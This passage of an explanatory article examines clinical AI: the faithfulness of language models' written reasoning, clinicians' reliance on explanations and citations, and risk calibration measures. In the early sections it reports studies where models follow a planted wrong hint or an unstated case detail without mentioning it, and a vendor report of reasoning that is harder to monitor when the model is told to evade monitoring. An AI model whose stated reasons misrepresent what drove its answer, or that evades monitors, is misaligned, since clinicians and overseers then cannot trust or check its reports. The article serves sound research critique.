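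The other 90% of the reasons weren't necessarily false. Suppose Mrs Hall had mottled skin as well as a raised lactate, and either would justify treating her as high risk. A careful doctor would cite both, and would give the same advice if one were missing. Removing one finding at a time can't distinguish a reason that mattered but had a backup from one that played no part, so the researchers describe the test as a lower bound on the influence of the stated reasons.

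They also found that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, which they interpret as likely evidence of unfaithfulness. This interpretation is less convincing, because each model had answered only 8 to 14 of the 100 questions wrongly, and a model that is unsure of an answer may change it after almost any edit. Overall, the deletions spoiled more answers than they corrected, lowering average accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points.

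The hints provide stronger evidence. The researchers added a line identifying a wrong option as correct. Gemini chose that option 85% of the time, Claude 80% and ChatGPT 74%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these tests, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. A subtler cue, making option B the correct answer to every example question, had little effect, and the models rarely chose B wrongly.

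The ambulance crew's note of "?sepsis" could affect an agent the way a hint does. A colleague's suspicion is legitimate evidence, but Mrs Hall's doctor needs to know whether the agent relied on it. Otherwise the doctor may count the crew's guess twice, once when she reads their sheet and again when the agent appears to confirm it.

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar deletion test in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, using six models and 150 MedQA questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and deleting a concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time (21% for correct answers and 40% for incorrect ones). The researchers call this difference a paradox. A simpler explanation is that a clear-cut case contains several findings that point to the right answer, so deleting one doesn't change the answer.

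Random variation probably contributed as well. Models that answered less consistently when the researchers merely repeated a question also changed their answers more often after a deletion, and some of those changes would have happened anyway. In one worked example, about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, the researchers count three of the five cited concepts as genuine causes. Two of these three, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, are conditions the model inferred. Neither appears in the paper's description of the baby, so it is unclear what the researchers deleted.

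Deletion tests start from the reasons a model gives, so they can't find the ones it omits. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) instead measured how much each detail of a case affected the model's answer, and compared this with how often its explanations mentioned that detail. In one case, the patient's mental status on arrival affected Claude's answers more than any other detail, yet Claude's explanations never mentioned it. Across 30 questions, the explanations of GPT-3.5, an older model, had a faithfulness score of 0.50, where 1 would be perfect. With so few questions, the true score could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.18 to 0.77.

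Researchers can also edit the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes to match. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), on models that interpret medical images, warns that such a model may defer to whatever text the researchers insert. If so, a changed answer would not show that the model normally relies on its own reasoning.

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that the deletion test by Afolabi and colleagues covers only multiple-choice questions, and calls for a version in which models write their own list of possible diagnoses. The experiments on MedQA also didn't involve agents that open records and call tools. A hospital could adapt the method by hiding Mrs Hall's lactate and rerunning the whole workflow. It would need several runs with the lactate and several without it to separate the lactate's effect from random variation.

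### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study a model's internal activity, the numbers it calculates between receiving a question and producing an answer. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025), Hiba Ahsan and colleagues found that language models represented a patient's gender mainly in their middle layers, and that altering this activity could change a prediction such as the patient's risk of depression. The representation of race was more spread out and harder to alter.

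In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* (2025), Ahsan and Byron Wallace found a feature inside a model that responded to terms such as "African American" and also to words such as "incarceration". Strengthening the feature raised the model's estimate of how likely a patient was to become belligerent. The model's written explanation would probably not mention such an association. Adjusting the feature to reduce bias helped in simple settings but worked less well on realistic clinical tasks.

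These methods can test for a suspected influence, but they don't yet give a doctor a full account of why a model recommended antibiotics for one patient. They also require access to the model's internals, which companies don't usually provide for commercial models such as the three that Afolabi and colleagues tested.

### Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator

An AI system can perform well and still show its process. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system in which one language model plays five doctors. "Dr. Hypothesis" lists the three most likely diagnoses with their probabilities and keeps the list up to date, while "Dr. Challenger" looks for evidence against the leading one. The other three choose tests, limit costs and check the panel's work for consistency.

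The researchers tested the panel on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The panel started with a few sentences about the patient and had to request every further finding from a second language model that had the full case. Using OpenAI's o3 model, the panel diagnosed 80% of cases correctly, at an average cost of about $2,400 for visits and tests. A version that combined several panels reached 85.5% at $7,184. On the 56 most recent cases, 21 doctors correctly diagnosed an average of 20%, at $2,963.

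The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage. They were all generalists, while the cases often called for specialists, and they weren't allowed to use search engines or other online resources. The cases included no healthy patients, so the study couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a healthy person with a disease.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. The panel considered a toxin in its first round, asked about sanitizer before ordering tests, and reached the right diagnosis for $795. Working alone, o3 pursued antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis for $3,431. A doctor can see in the panel's record when it first considered poisoning and which answer from the patient supported it.

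Most of the accuracy came from the language model rather than the panel. On its own, o3 diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly. The standard panel raised this to 81.9%, a gain that was not statistically significant, and cut the cost from $7,850 to $4,735. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel. A language model also writes the panel's debate, and measures of accuracy and cost can't show whether Dr. Challenger's objections changed a diagnosis.

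### What happens to interpretability as performance rises

If interpretability means a complete log of actions, it doesn't have to fall as performance rises, because software can log a language model's tool calls however capable the model is. The two can even improve together. Vivaldi's calculations and MAI-DxO's questions are easier to check than an answer from a single prompt, and both systems also did better on some tasks.

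Developers determine whether the log is complete. It should include the model's version, its standing instructions and anything it retrieved from memory, because any of these could change the advice. Wang and colleagues found that few systems were reported to have logs protected against later alteration, which could matter if a patient sues. The written reasoning of some models is also hidden. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of failures in search agents, included only models with visible reasoning, because detailed auditing required it.

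More accurate models do not necessarily give more faithful written reasoning. In the test by Bolla and colleagues, MiniMax-M2.5 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 were 83% and 82% accurate, but deleting a cited concept changed MiniMax's answer 13% of the time and DeepSeek's 33%.

A model's written reasoning may become less informative as the model becomes more capable. According to the review of earlier work in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, but a model can keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. A more capable model may need less written reasoning for the same case, so more of what it writes could play no part in reaching its answer.

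OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with its new model GPT-6 Astra, reports a decline in a related property, monitorability. People or software reading Astra's reasoning are less likely to detect misbehaviour than they were with its predecessor. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, which is very different from asking it for medical advice. OpenAI also found Astra better than its predecessor on separate evaluations of alignment. Still, a hospital that upgrades to a more capable model can't assume that the new model's explanations will be at least as faithful as the old one's.

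Almost every added step increases the time needed to read a trace. Vivaldi used 13 to 38 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes) as the single prompt. With GPT 5.2, it averaged about 132,000 tokens and eight minutes per patient. Some of the extra tokens came from the coder agent, which repeatedly wrote ≤ where the programming language requires <= and then corrected itself.

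A token is roughly three-quarters of a word, so 132,000 tokens would take about seven hours to read at 240 words a minute. Much of that text is repetition, because each agent receives the case again, but even a tenth of it would take about forty minutes. In Microsoft's study, doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes on an entire case. Mrs Hall's doctor has to start antibiotics within an hour while also caring for other patients.

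In practice Mrs Hall's doctor will read a summary, probably written by a language model. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, point out that reviewers who can see a log still have to work out which steps matter for a conclusion. Their software links each claim to the actions, files and checks that support it. They demonstrated it on coding and data analysis, but the same approach could work for clinical advice. The doctor could follow the links to the lactate of 2.6, the NEWS2 of 6 and NICE's rule for moderate-risk patients, and confirm in a minute or two that they justify antibiotics within the hour. The links wouldn't show whether the agent would have given the same advice without the ambulance crew's note.

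## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

Links from the advice to the lactate and the guideline are only useful to Mrs Hall's doctor if they improve her decisions. She should accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Following wrong advice is called over-reliance, or automation bias when it comes from a habit of deferring to machines. She can also make the opposite mistake and ignore correct advice.

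In principle, an explanation could help a doctor notice when advice is wrong, because the reasons for it are poor, and could persuade her to accept correct advice that contradicts her first impression. In studies that gave clinicians AI advice with and without explanations, the explanations often increased clinicians' trust, but they improved decisions only slightly and did little to stop clinicians from following wrong advice.

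### Heat maps and biased predictions

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran one of the largest of these experiments, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some cases came with predictions from an ordinary AI model, and others with predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw a heat map with each prediction.

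Without AI, participants were right 73% of the time. The ordinary predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps. The biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with heat maps. The heat maps therefore recovered only about two of the eleven lost points, and even that could be due to chance, since the plausible effects ranged from a further loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 7.

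The biased models' heat maps marked parts of the X-ray that had no bearing on the diagnosis, which should have exposed the bias. But, as Ghassemi and colleagues had objected, clinicians have to guess which feature of those areas the model used.

Heat maps also added little to the benefit of seeing a model's prediction. In *Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance and its explanation on the glioma grading task* (2024), Weina Jin and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, from MRI scans. The neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The prediction clearly helped, but the extra 0.8 points with the heat map could easily be due to chance.

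### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

Explanations might work better if they named the feature that mattered. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this. It looks for features that dermatologists already use, such as grey patterns or thick branched lines, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. It then lists the features in words and outlines them on the image.

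The researchers asked 116 clinicians to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles, first alone, then with the system's diagnosis, and then with its explanation too. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that a clinician identifies correctly. A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), tested 76 dermatologists with an improved system. It compared giving them the diagnosis with and without the explanation, and tracked their eye movements.

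| Experiment | Clinicians | Alone | With AI diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, glioma | 35 | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Chanda and colleagues, melanoma, 2024 | 116 | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Chanda and colleagues, melanoma, 2025 | 76 | Not measured | 79.9% | 82.7% |

In a 2024 study, explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the system by 18%, but their accuracy rose by only 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. Clinicians also agreed with the system more often. When the system was wrong, their agreement rose from 63% to 67.9%. That increase could also be due to chance, but explanations should make clinicians less likely to agree with a wrong answer.

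The system also displayed its confidence in each diagnosis, but this did not affect trust. The average trust score was 6.95 for confident predictions and 6.96 for uncertain ones.

The gain of 2.8 points in 2025 was statistically significant but small. Each dermatologist judged 16 images, so the gain is less than half an image per person. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did equally well. Everyone saw the explanations on a second pass through the same images, so practice may account for part of the gain.

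Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why explanations helped in 2025 but not in 2024. The newer system was more accurate and showed only its most confident explanation instead of all of them. The dermatologists also no longer had to rate their confidence and trust for every image. These reasons are sensible, but the difference between the two results may be due to chance. Judging by the reported P values, the 2024 data are compatible with a gain of almost 3 points, and the 2025 data with a gain of less than 1.

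The eye tracking shows that dermatologists didn't simply defer to the system. With explanations, their eyes stopped on the screen an average of 22.7 times when they disagreed with the system and 16.7 times when they agreed. Without explanations, they also looked longer when they disagreed, so the extra scrutiny came from the disagreement rather than the explanations.

### The format of the explanation and the reliability of the advice

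Perhaps the explanations were just badly presented. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested explanations in the form of a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. They had 22 general practitioners diagnose lung lesions with advice from a conversational AI, and varied how often the advice was wrong. Each doctor diagnosed 40 patients, choosing from three possible answers for each.

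| Condition | Accuracy | Average time per case | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93 s | 4.05 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 106 s | 3.53 |
| Table | 96.8% | 88 s | 3.02 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 92 s | 4.17 |
| More reliable advice | 97.5% | 88 s | 4.66 |
| Less reliable advice | 95.5% | 102 s | 2.72 |

The explanation format affected doctors' trust but did not significantly affect their accuracy. They trusted highlighted text much more than tables, although they were about equally accurate with both. The accuracy gap between the best and worst formats was about four decisions out of 220. Reliability had a statistically significant effect on accuracy and a much larger effect on trust.

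The fastest format also depended on how reliable the advice was. Decision trees were fastest when the advice was reliable, at 79 seconds per case. When it was less reliable, they took 107 seconds, while tables took 91. Chu and colleagues suggest that doctors spent the extra time checking the advice.

This experiment can't rule out that the format of an explanation matters for harder decisions, because the doctors got nearly every case right and had little room to improve. Every condition included some explanation, so the experiment also didn't compare having an explanation with having none.

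### Two measures of reliance

Average accuracy can rise even if some doctors abandon correct answers for wrong ones. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) therefore counted helpful and harmful changes separately in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, an agent that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, searches again if it hasn't found enough evidence, and then answers with citations.

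In the experiment, 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and either kept or changed their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across the 736 decisions. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse.

Relative AI reliance measures how often doctors accept advice that would correct their mistake:

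relative AI reliance = times the doctor switched to the correct advice ÷ times the doctor was wrong at first and the advice was right

In the CORA experiment, this was 110 ÷ 171, or 64.3%. Relative self-reliance measures how often doctors resist advice that would mislead them:

relative self-reliance = times the doctor kept the correct answer ÷ times the doctor was right at first and the advice was wrong

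This was 31 ÷ 48, or 64.6%. Ideally both rates would be 100%. A doctor who always followed CORA would have 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and a doctor who always ignored it would have the reverse.

In 61 decisions, the physicians rejected correct advice from CORA that would have fixed an error, and in 17 they gave up a correct answer for CORA's wrong one. The counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians would have scored about five points higher on this test if they had copied all of CORA's answers.

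Copying CORA's answers would not be a sensible policy in a clinic. The researchers used only the questions for which CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient, which made up 45.5% of the full set. Its accuracy on the rest could be much lower.

### Citations that seem to support the answer

The physicians' use of CORA's advice depended heavily on whether they thought that at least one citation supported it:

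| Situation | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

A citation that seemed to support CORA's advice raised physicians' adoption of correct advice from 34% to 76.9%. It also cut their resistance to wrong advice from 92% to 34.8%, with physicians giving up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

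The same figures suggest that citations made physicians more willing to change their minds but not much better at choosing when to. With apparent support, they abandoned their answer 77% of the time when CORA was right and 65% of the time when it was wrong. Without it, the figures were 34% and 8%.

Physicians still had good reason to give the citations some weight. For each of 192 questions, three physicians rated whether the citations supported CORA's answer. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where a majority saw support, and on 65.8% of the others. Good citations were therefore evidence that an answer was right, although 7.1% of the answers with majority support were still wrong.

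An agent can cite a genuine, relevant guideline that doesn't support its recommendation. Suppose Mrs Hall had a normal lactate and no other sign that put her above moderate risk, and an agent still recommended antibiotics within the hour. It could cite NICE's rule that high-risk patients need them within that time, but the rule wouldn't apply to her. Her doctor would have to check her risk category as well as the citation.

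The CORA result doesn't prove that citations caused the physicians to follow wrong advice, because the physicians rated the citations themselves and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Chanda and colleagues told participants to rate the citations regardless of whether they believed the answer. But the physicians gave their ratings after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have rated its citations more generously. The difficulty of a question may also have affected both the rating and the decision.

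The result for wrong advice with apparent support is also imprecise, because it rests on only 23 decisions. The true resistance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. Even the top of that range is well below 79%, the lower limit for advice without apparent support, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The experiment also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, and no group that reconsidered the questions without help, so part of the overall gain in accuracy may have come from a second look. The physicians had to rate every citation before they could continue. A busy doctor might notice only that citations exist, and it is unclear whether that would make her more or less likely to follow wrong advice.

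### Deliberate errors and warnings

A randomised trial in Pakistan provides clearer evidence that wrong advice from a language model harms physicians' diagnostic reasoning. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. That group averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice.

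All the physicians had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The errors still affected them, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced the harm. The advice was displayed without sources, so although citations may increase over-reliance, doctors can over-rely on a language model without them.

Reminding doctors that the advice may be wrong doesn't seem to be enough either. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024) gave 20 physicians in Japan 20 written cases, each with a list of ten possible diagnoses from an AI system that takes patients' histories. The list included the correct diagnosis in half the cases. Ten of the physicians also had to say whether they thought the list included it.

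The physicians who answered this question diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and with ten people in each group the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. When the list contained the correct diagnosis, the physicians who answered the question recognised this 87% of the time, but when the correct diagnosis was missing, they noticed only 36% of the time.

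A physician can confirm that a list is good by spotting the right diagnosis on it, but to know that it's bad, she has to think of the missing diagnosis herself. Telling her to be critical doesn't give her the knowledge to do that. The physicians also had only three minutes per case.

### Why physicians prefer an agent's trace

The experiments so far mostly tested short explanations. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked three physicians to evaluate full traces from OpenAI's o3 model on 315 cases that included medical images. One version of o3 could search the literature, analyse images and use calculators, while the other had no tools.

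The physicians preferred the trace with tools in 265 cases (84.1%). The researchers counted the other 50 as rejections, including any in which a physician rejected both traces. The most common reason for a preference was that the agent cited literature or guidelines (119 cases), and the most common reason for a rejection was that it kept searching or criticising its own work without making progress (21 cases).

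One case shows why physicians might like these traces. A young woman had a dangerously fast heartbeat and poorly controlled asthma. Both versions started with adenosine, the standard drug. The agent then searched for whether adenosine was safe for patients with asthma, found a guideline warning, and recommended verapamil, the reference answer. A physician could check the warning and the patient's asthma history.

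But the agent answered only 110 of the 315 cases (34.9%) correctly. Even if the physicians preferred its trace in all 110, the other 155 of the 265 traces they judged more professional than the alternative led to a wrong answer.

The physicians also ranked the final answers of both versions and of GPT-4o, an older model that answers without step-by-step reasoning. Yan and colleagues counted it as over-reliance when physicians ranked a wrong answer first. This happened with 49 of the agent's wrong answers (23.9%) and 67 of those from o3 without tools (27.4%). Those 49 made up almost a third of the 154 agent answers ranked first.

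"Over-reliance" is a strong term for a ranking. Someone who has to rank three wrong answers must put one first, and nobody in the study treated a patient or gave up a diagnosis of their own. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of a visible trace, because the version with tools was right more often and the physicians may have preferred it for that reason. A language model judged which answers were correct, and three physicians are too few to represent the profession.

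The researchers chose o3, an older model, because newer models no longer showed enough of their traces. Many doctors may therefore never see the kind of record the three physicians preferred.

### The clinician, the model, or both

Most of these experiments compare clinicians with AI against clinicians without it. A hospital should also check how the model performs alone, because if clinicians' changes make its predictions worse on average, their review is not the safeguard it seems. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, reanalysed two earlier studies that recorded results for the clinician alone, the model alone and the two together on the same cases. One was the 2024 melanoma study, and in the other, clinicians read chest X-rays. Together the studies supplied 8,723 reads, each one clinician's judgement of one case.

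The researchers scored each stated probability with the formula 1 − (p − y)², where p is the probability and y is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. The score is higher the closer the probability is to the outcome, so confident wrong answers score lowest. If Mrs Hall's doctor gives a 70% probability of pneumonia and Mrs Hall has it, the score is 1 − 0.3², or 0.91. If Mrs Hall doesn't have it, the score is 1 − 0.7², or 0.51.

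| Setting | Reads | Assisted clinician minus clinician alone | Assisted clinician minus model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, design 2, no history | 1,980 | +0.0056 | −0.0175 |
| Chest X-ray, design 2, with history | 1,977 | +0.0024 | −0.0143 |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, no history | 875 | +0.0185 | −0.0246 |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, with history | 875 | +0.0106 | −0.0157 |
| Melanoma, AI diagnosis | 1,508 | +0.0836 | −0.0206 |
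| Melanoma, AI diagnosis with explanation | 1,508 | +0.0713 | −0.0328 |

In all six settings, clinicians with AI scored higher than clinicians alone but lower than the model alone. The gains over clinicians alone were uncertain in the two X-ray settings with a patient history. Assisted clinicians came closer to the model in those settings, perhaps because the history gave them something useful to add, but this could also be chance.

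In the original study, explanations slightly raised the share of correct melanoma diagnoses, but the melanoma rows show that they also lowered the probability score by about 0.012. The rise in clinicians' confidence may explain this, because a wrong answer lowers the score more when the clinician is more confident in it. The drop is small compared with the uncertainty in the data, so it is only weak evidence that explanations made clinicians overconfident.

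These results don't justify removing the clinician. In both studies, people judged prepared cases, and nobody examined a patient, ordered another test or noticed that the software had the wrong person's record. The clinicians had also judged some cases more than once, which may have affected their later answers. But the results undermine the assumption that clinicians who review a model's output will correct more errors than they introduce. Hospitals need to measure whether this is true of each system.

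Reviewers can improve on a model when they contribute something it lacks. Khosravi and Huo cite a coding benchmark designed for collaboration, on which programmers alone passed 18.9% of tasks, an AI agent alone passed fewer than 1%, and the two together passed 31.1%. In medicine, a reviewer might contribute findings from a physical examination or a conversation with the family, which reader studies leave out.

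### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments' findings about explanations differ less than their titles suggest. When the AI's advice was ordinary, adding an explanation raised accuracy by 1.5 points in Jabbour's experiment, 0.8 in the glioma study, and 0.9 and 2.8 in the melanoma studies. Effects this small can easily be statistically significant in one study and not in another.

The effect of the advice itself varies much more, largely because some experiments used much more wrong advice than others. Suppose doctors correctly diagnose 70 of 100 patients on their own and have the same two reliance rates as the physicians in the CORA experiment. Suppose also that the software is equally likely to be right whether or not the doctors' own diagnosis is correct.

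| Software's accuracy | Errors corrected | Correct answers abandoned | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 17.4 | 2.5 | +14.9 points |
| 60% | 11.6 | 9.9 | +1.7 points |
| 30% | 5.8 | 17.4 | −11.6 points |

The doctors behave the same way in every row, yet the software looks very helpful in the first and dangerous in the last. Real doctors would probably learn to distrust software that was wrong 70% of the time, as the general practitioners in Chu and colleagues' experiment did when the advice became less reliable. But participants who see only a few cases have little time to learn this. A result from one experiment therefore can't be applied to a hospital whose software has a different error rate.

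The effect may also depend on the type of explanation. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated AI explanations in medical imaging. In several studies, explanations that used similar past cases or named medical concepts were associated with better opinions and performance among clinicians. Heat maps and other methods that show how much each input contributed to a prediction more often improved opinions, but their effects on decisions were less clear.

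That pattern fits the weak results for heat maps in the X-ray and glioma experiments, but it fits the melanoma studies less well, since both used named concepts and only one found a significant gain. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence methodologically fragile, and few of the studies compared different types of explanation under the same conditions with enough clinicians to be conclusive.

Some of the apparent disagreement also arises because studies measure different things. Physicians often say they like an explanation when asked, but this is little evidence of whether they will reject wrong advice. Chanda and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for cases in which the clinician and the system disagree, especially those in which the system is wrong.

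Such figures would also help the doctor making the decision. Of the 219 disagreements in the CORA experiment in which either the physician or CORA was right, CORA was right in 171 (78%). Even when no citation seemed to support its answer, it was right in 50 of 75. The physicians didn't know this, and mostly kept their own answers in those cases. If Mrs Hall's doctor disagrees with the agent about antibiotics, she needs a similar figure for patients like Mrs Hall, and neither a citation nor a heat map provides one.

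## Calibration of a predicted risk

Mrs Hall's doctor can't tell from the screen whether a predicted risk of 40% is well calibrated, even though the risk model seems to provide the figure the doctor is missing. To find out, someone has to compare the model's predicted risks with what happened to earlier patients.

Suppose a hospital makes this comparison for a model that estimates the risk of sepsis in patients with a fever. The model estimated a 20% risk for each of 1,000 patients, and 100 of them had sepsis. The hospital advises antibiotics for anyone with an estimated risk above 15%, so it advised antibiotics for all 1,000.

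### Errors in the average and in the spread

The simplest measure is the observed-to-expected ratio (O:E), which divides the number of patients who had the outcome by the number the model predicted:

O:E = Σy ÷ Σp

The observed-to-expected ratio is the number of patients who had sepsis divided by the sum of all patients' predicted risks. For example, a model that gives 1,000 patients an average risk of 0.2 predicts 200 cases. If 100 of them had sepsis, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio below 1 means that the model overestimates risk on average, and a ratio above 1 means that it underestimates it.

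The calibration intercept, α, expresses the same error in log-odds:

log-odds of the outcome = α + L

L is the log-odds of the stated risk. The stated 20% has log-odds of −1.39 and the observed 10% has log-odds of −2.20, so the intercept α is −0.81. A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept of 0. The intercept is harder to interpret than the ratio, but adding it to L corrects these patients' risks.

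Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, calculate these and 30 other measures for ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They used data from 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91, but its O:E ratio was 1.23 and its intercept was 0.81. In log-odds, this error is as large as the sepsis model's but in the opposite direction. Its O:E ratio is closer to 1 than the sepsis model's because cancer was much more common among these women than sepsis was among the patients with a fever.

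Both measures can look perfect when a model gives every patient the wrong risk. Suppose the sepsis model had given half its patients a 10% risk and the other half 30%, and 20% of each half had sepsis. The errors would cancel out, so the ratio would be 1 and the intercept 0.

The calibration slope, β, detects this kind of error:

log-odds of the outcome = α + βL

A perfect calibration slope is 1. A slope below 1 means that the stated risks are too spread out, and a slope above 1 means that they are too close together. Calculating the slope requires patients with different stated risks. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk of sepsis and 100 of them have it, and gives another 1,000 patients a 50% risk and 200 of them have it. The stated odds in the two groups are 1 to 4 and 1 to 1, which differ by a factor of 4. The actual odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 4, which differ by a factor of only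 2.25. The slope is ln 2.25 ÷ ln 4, or 0.58.

A low slope often results from overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a model for coronary artery disease that had a slope of 0.63 and an intercept of −1.04 when researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The model overestimated risk even though the disease was more common in these patients (44%) than in those used to build it (31%). From those percentages alone, one would probably have expected it to underestimate risk.

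Even specialists misread the calibration slope. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* (Alabi, Akinpeloye and colleagues, 2025) describes a slope of 1.57 as severe overestimation. A slope of 1.57 means that the predicted risks were too close together, and their average could have been too high, too low or correct. A table in the supplement to the 2024 guidance by Van Calster and colleagues also swaps the meanings of slopes above and below 1, although the main text has them right.

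### Calibration curves and summary scores

A calibration curve plots the observed proportion of patients with the outcome against the stated risk. Researchers either sort patients into groups, often ten, and plot a point for each, or fit a smooth line through all the data. The curve of a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. The sepsis model's first 1,000 patients would appear as a point below the diagonal, at a stated risk of 20% and an observed proportion of 10%.

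The two papers by Van Calster and colleagues both recommend the calibration curve over any single number because it shows which predicted risks are too high or too low. For example, ADNEX's curve lay almost entirely above the diagonal, so the model underestimated risk across nearly the whole range. However, the curve's shape depends on how researchers group or smooth the data, and a precise curve needs many patients. The 2019 paper cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without.

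The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the grouped version of the curve into one number. It is the average gap between stated and observed risk, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (patients in group ÷ all patients) × |average stated risk − observed proportion|

The first 1,000 patients form a single group, with an ECE of |0.20 − 0.10| = 0.10. The ECE would also be 0.10 if 300 of them had sepsis instead of 100, although the model would then underestimate the risk. The ECE also depends on the grouping. For the earlier patients with stated risks of 10% and 30%, it is 0.10 if researchers keep the two halves separate and 0 if they combine them.

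The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated risk and the outcome:

Brier score = Σ(p − y)² ÷ n

Here n is the number of patients. A lower Brier score is better, whereas Khosravi and Huo subtracted the same squared difference from 1, so their scores rose with accuracy. The Brier score for the 1,000 patients is (100 × 0.8² + 900 × 0.2²) ÷ 1,000, or 0.100. It would be 0.090 if the model had correctly given each patient a 10% risk.

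The Brier score improves only by that small amount when a model stops doubling everyone's risk. The score mixes calibration with discrimination, and it depends heavily on how common the outcome is. ADNEX scored 0.133, which is worse than the sepsis model's score, although ADNEX separated patients very well and the sepsis model didn't separate these 1,000 at all. It is fairer to compare each model with one that gives everyone the average risk, which would score 0.090 for the sepsis patients and 0.25 for the women in the ADNEX data. ADNEX scores far better than this baseline, and the sepsis model scores slightly worse.

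### From a risk to a decision

None of these measures shows whether the hospital should use the model, because that depends on the treatment threshold, which implies a judgement about harm. A hospital that treats patients at a 15% risk accepts 85 unnecessary courses of antibiotics for every 15 needed ones, so it counts each unnecessary course as 15/85, or 0.176, of a needed one.

Net benefit applies this weight to the number of patients treated:

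net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP (true positives) is the number of patients above the threshold who have the outcome, FP (false positives) is the number above it who don't, and t is the threshold. For the 1,000 patients, net benefit is 0.100 − 0.900 × 0.176 = 0.100 − 0.159 = −0.059. Treating no one has a net benefit of 0, so the hospital would do better without the model. Following the model is as bad as withholding 59 needed courses of antibiotics per 1,000 patients.

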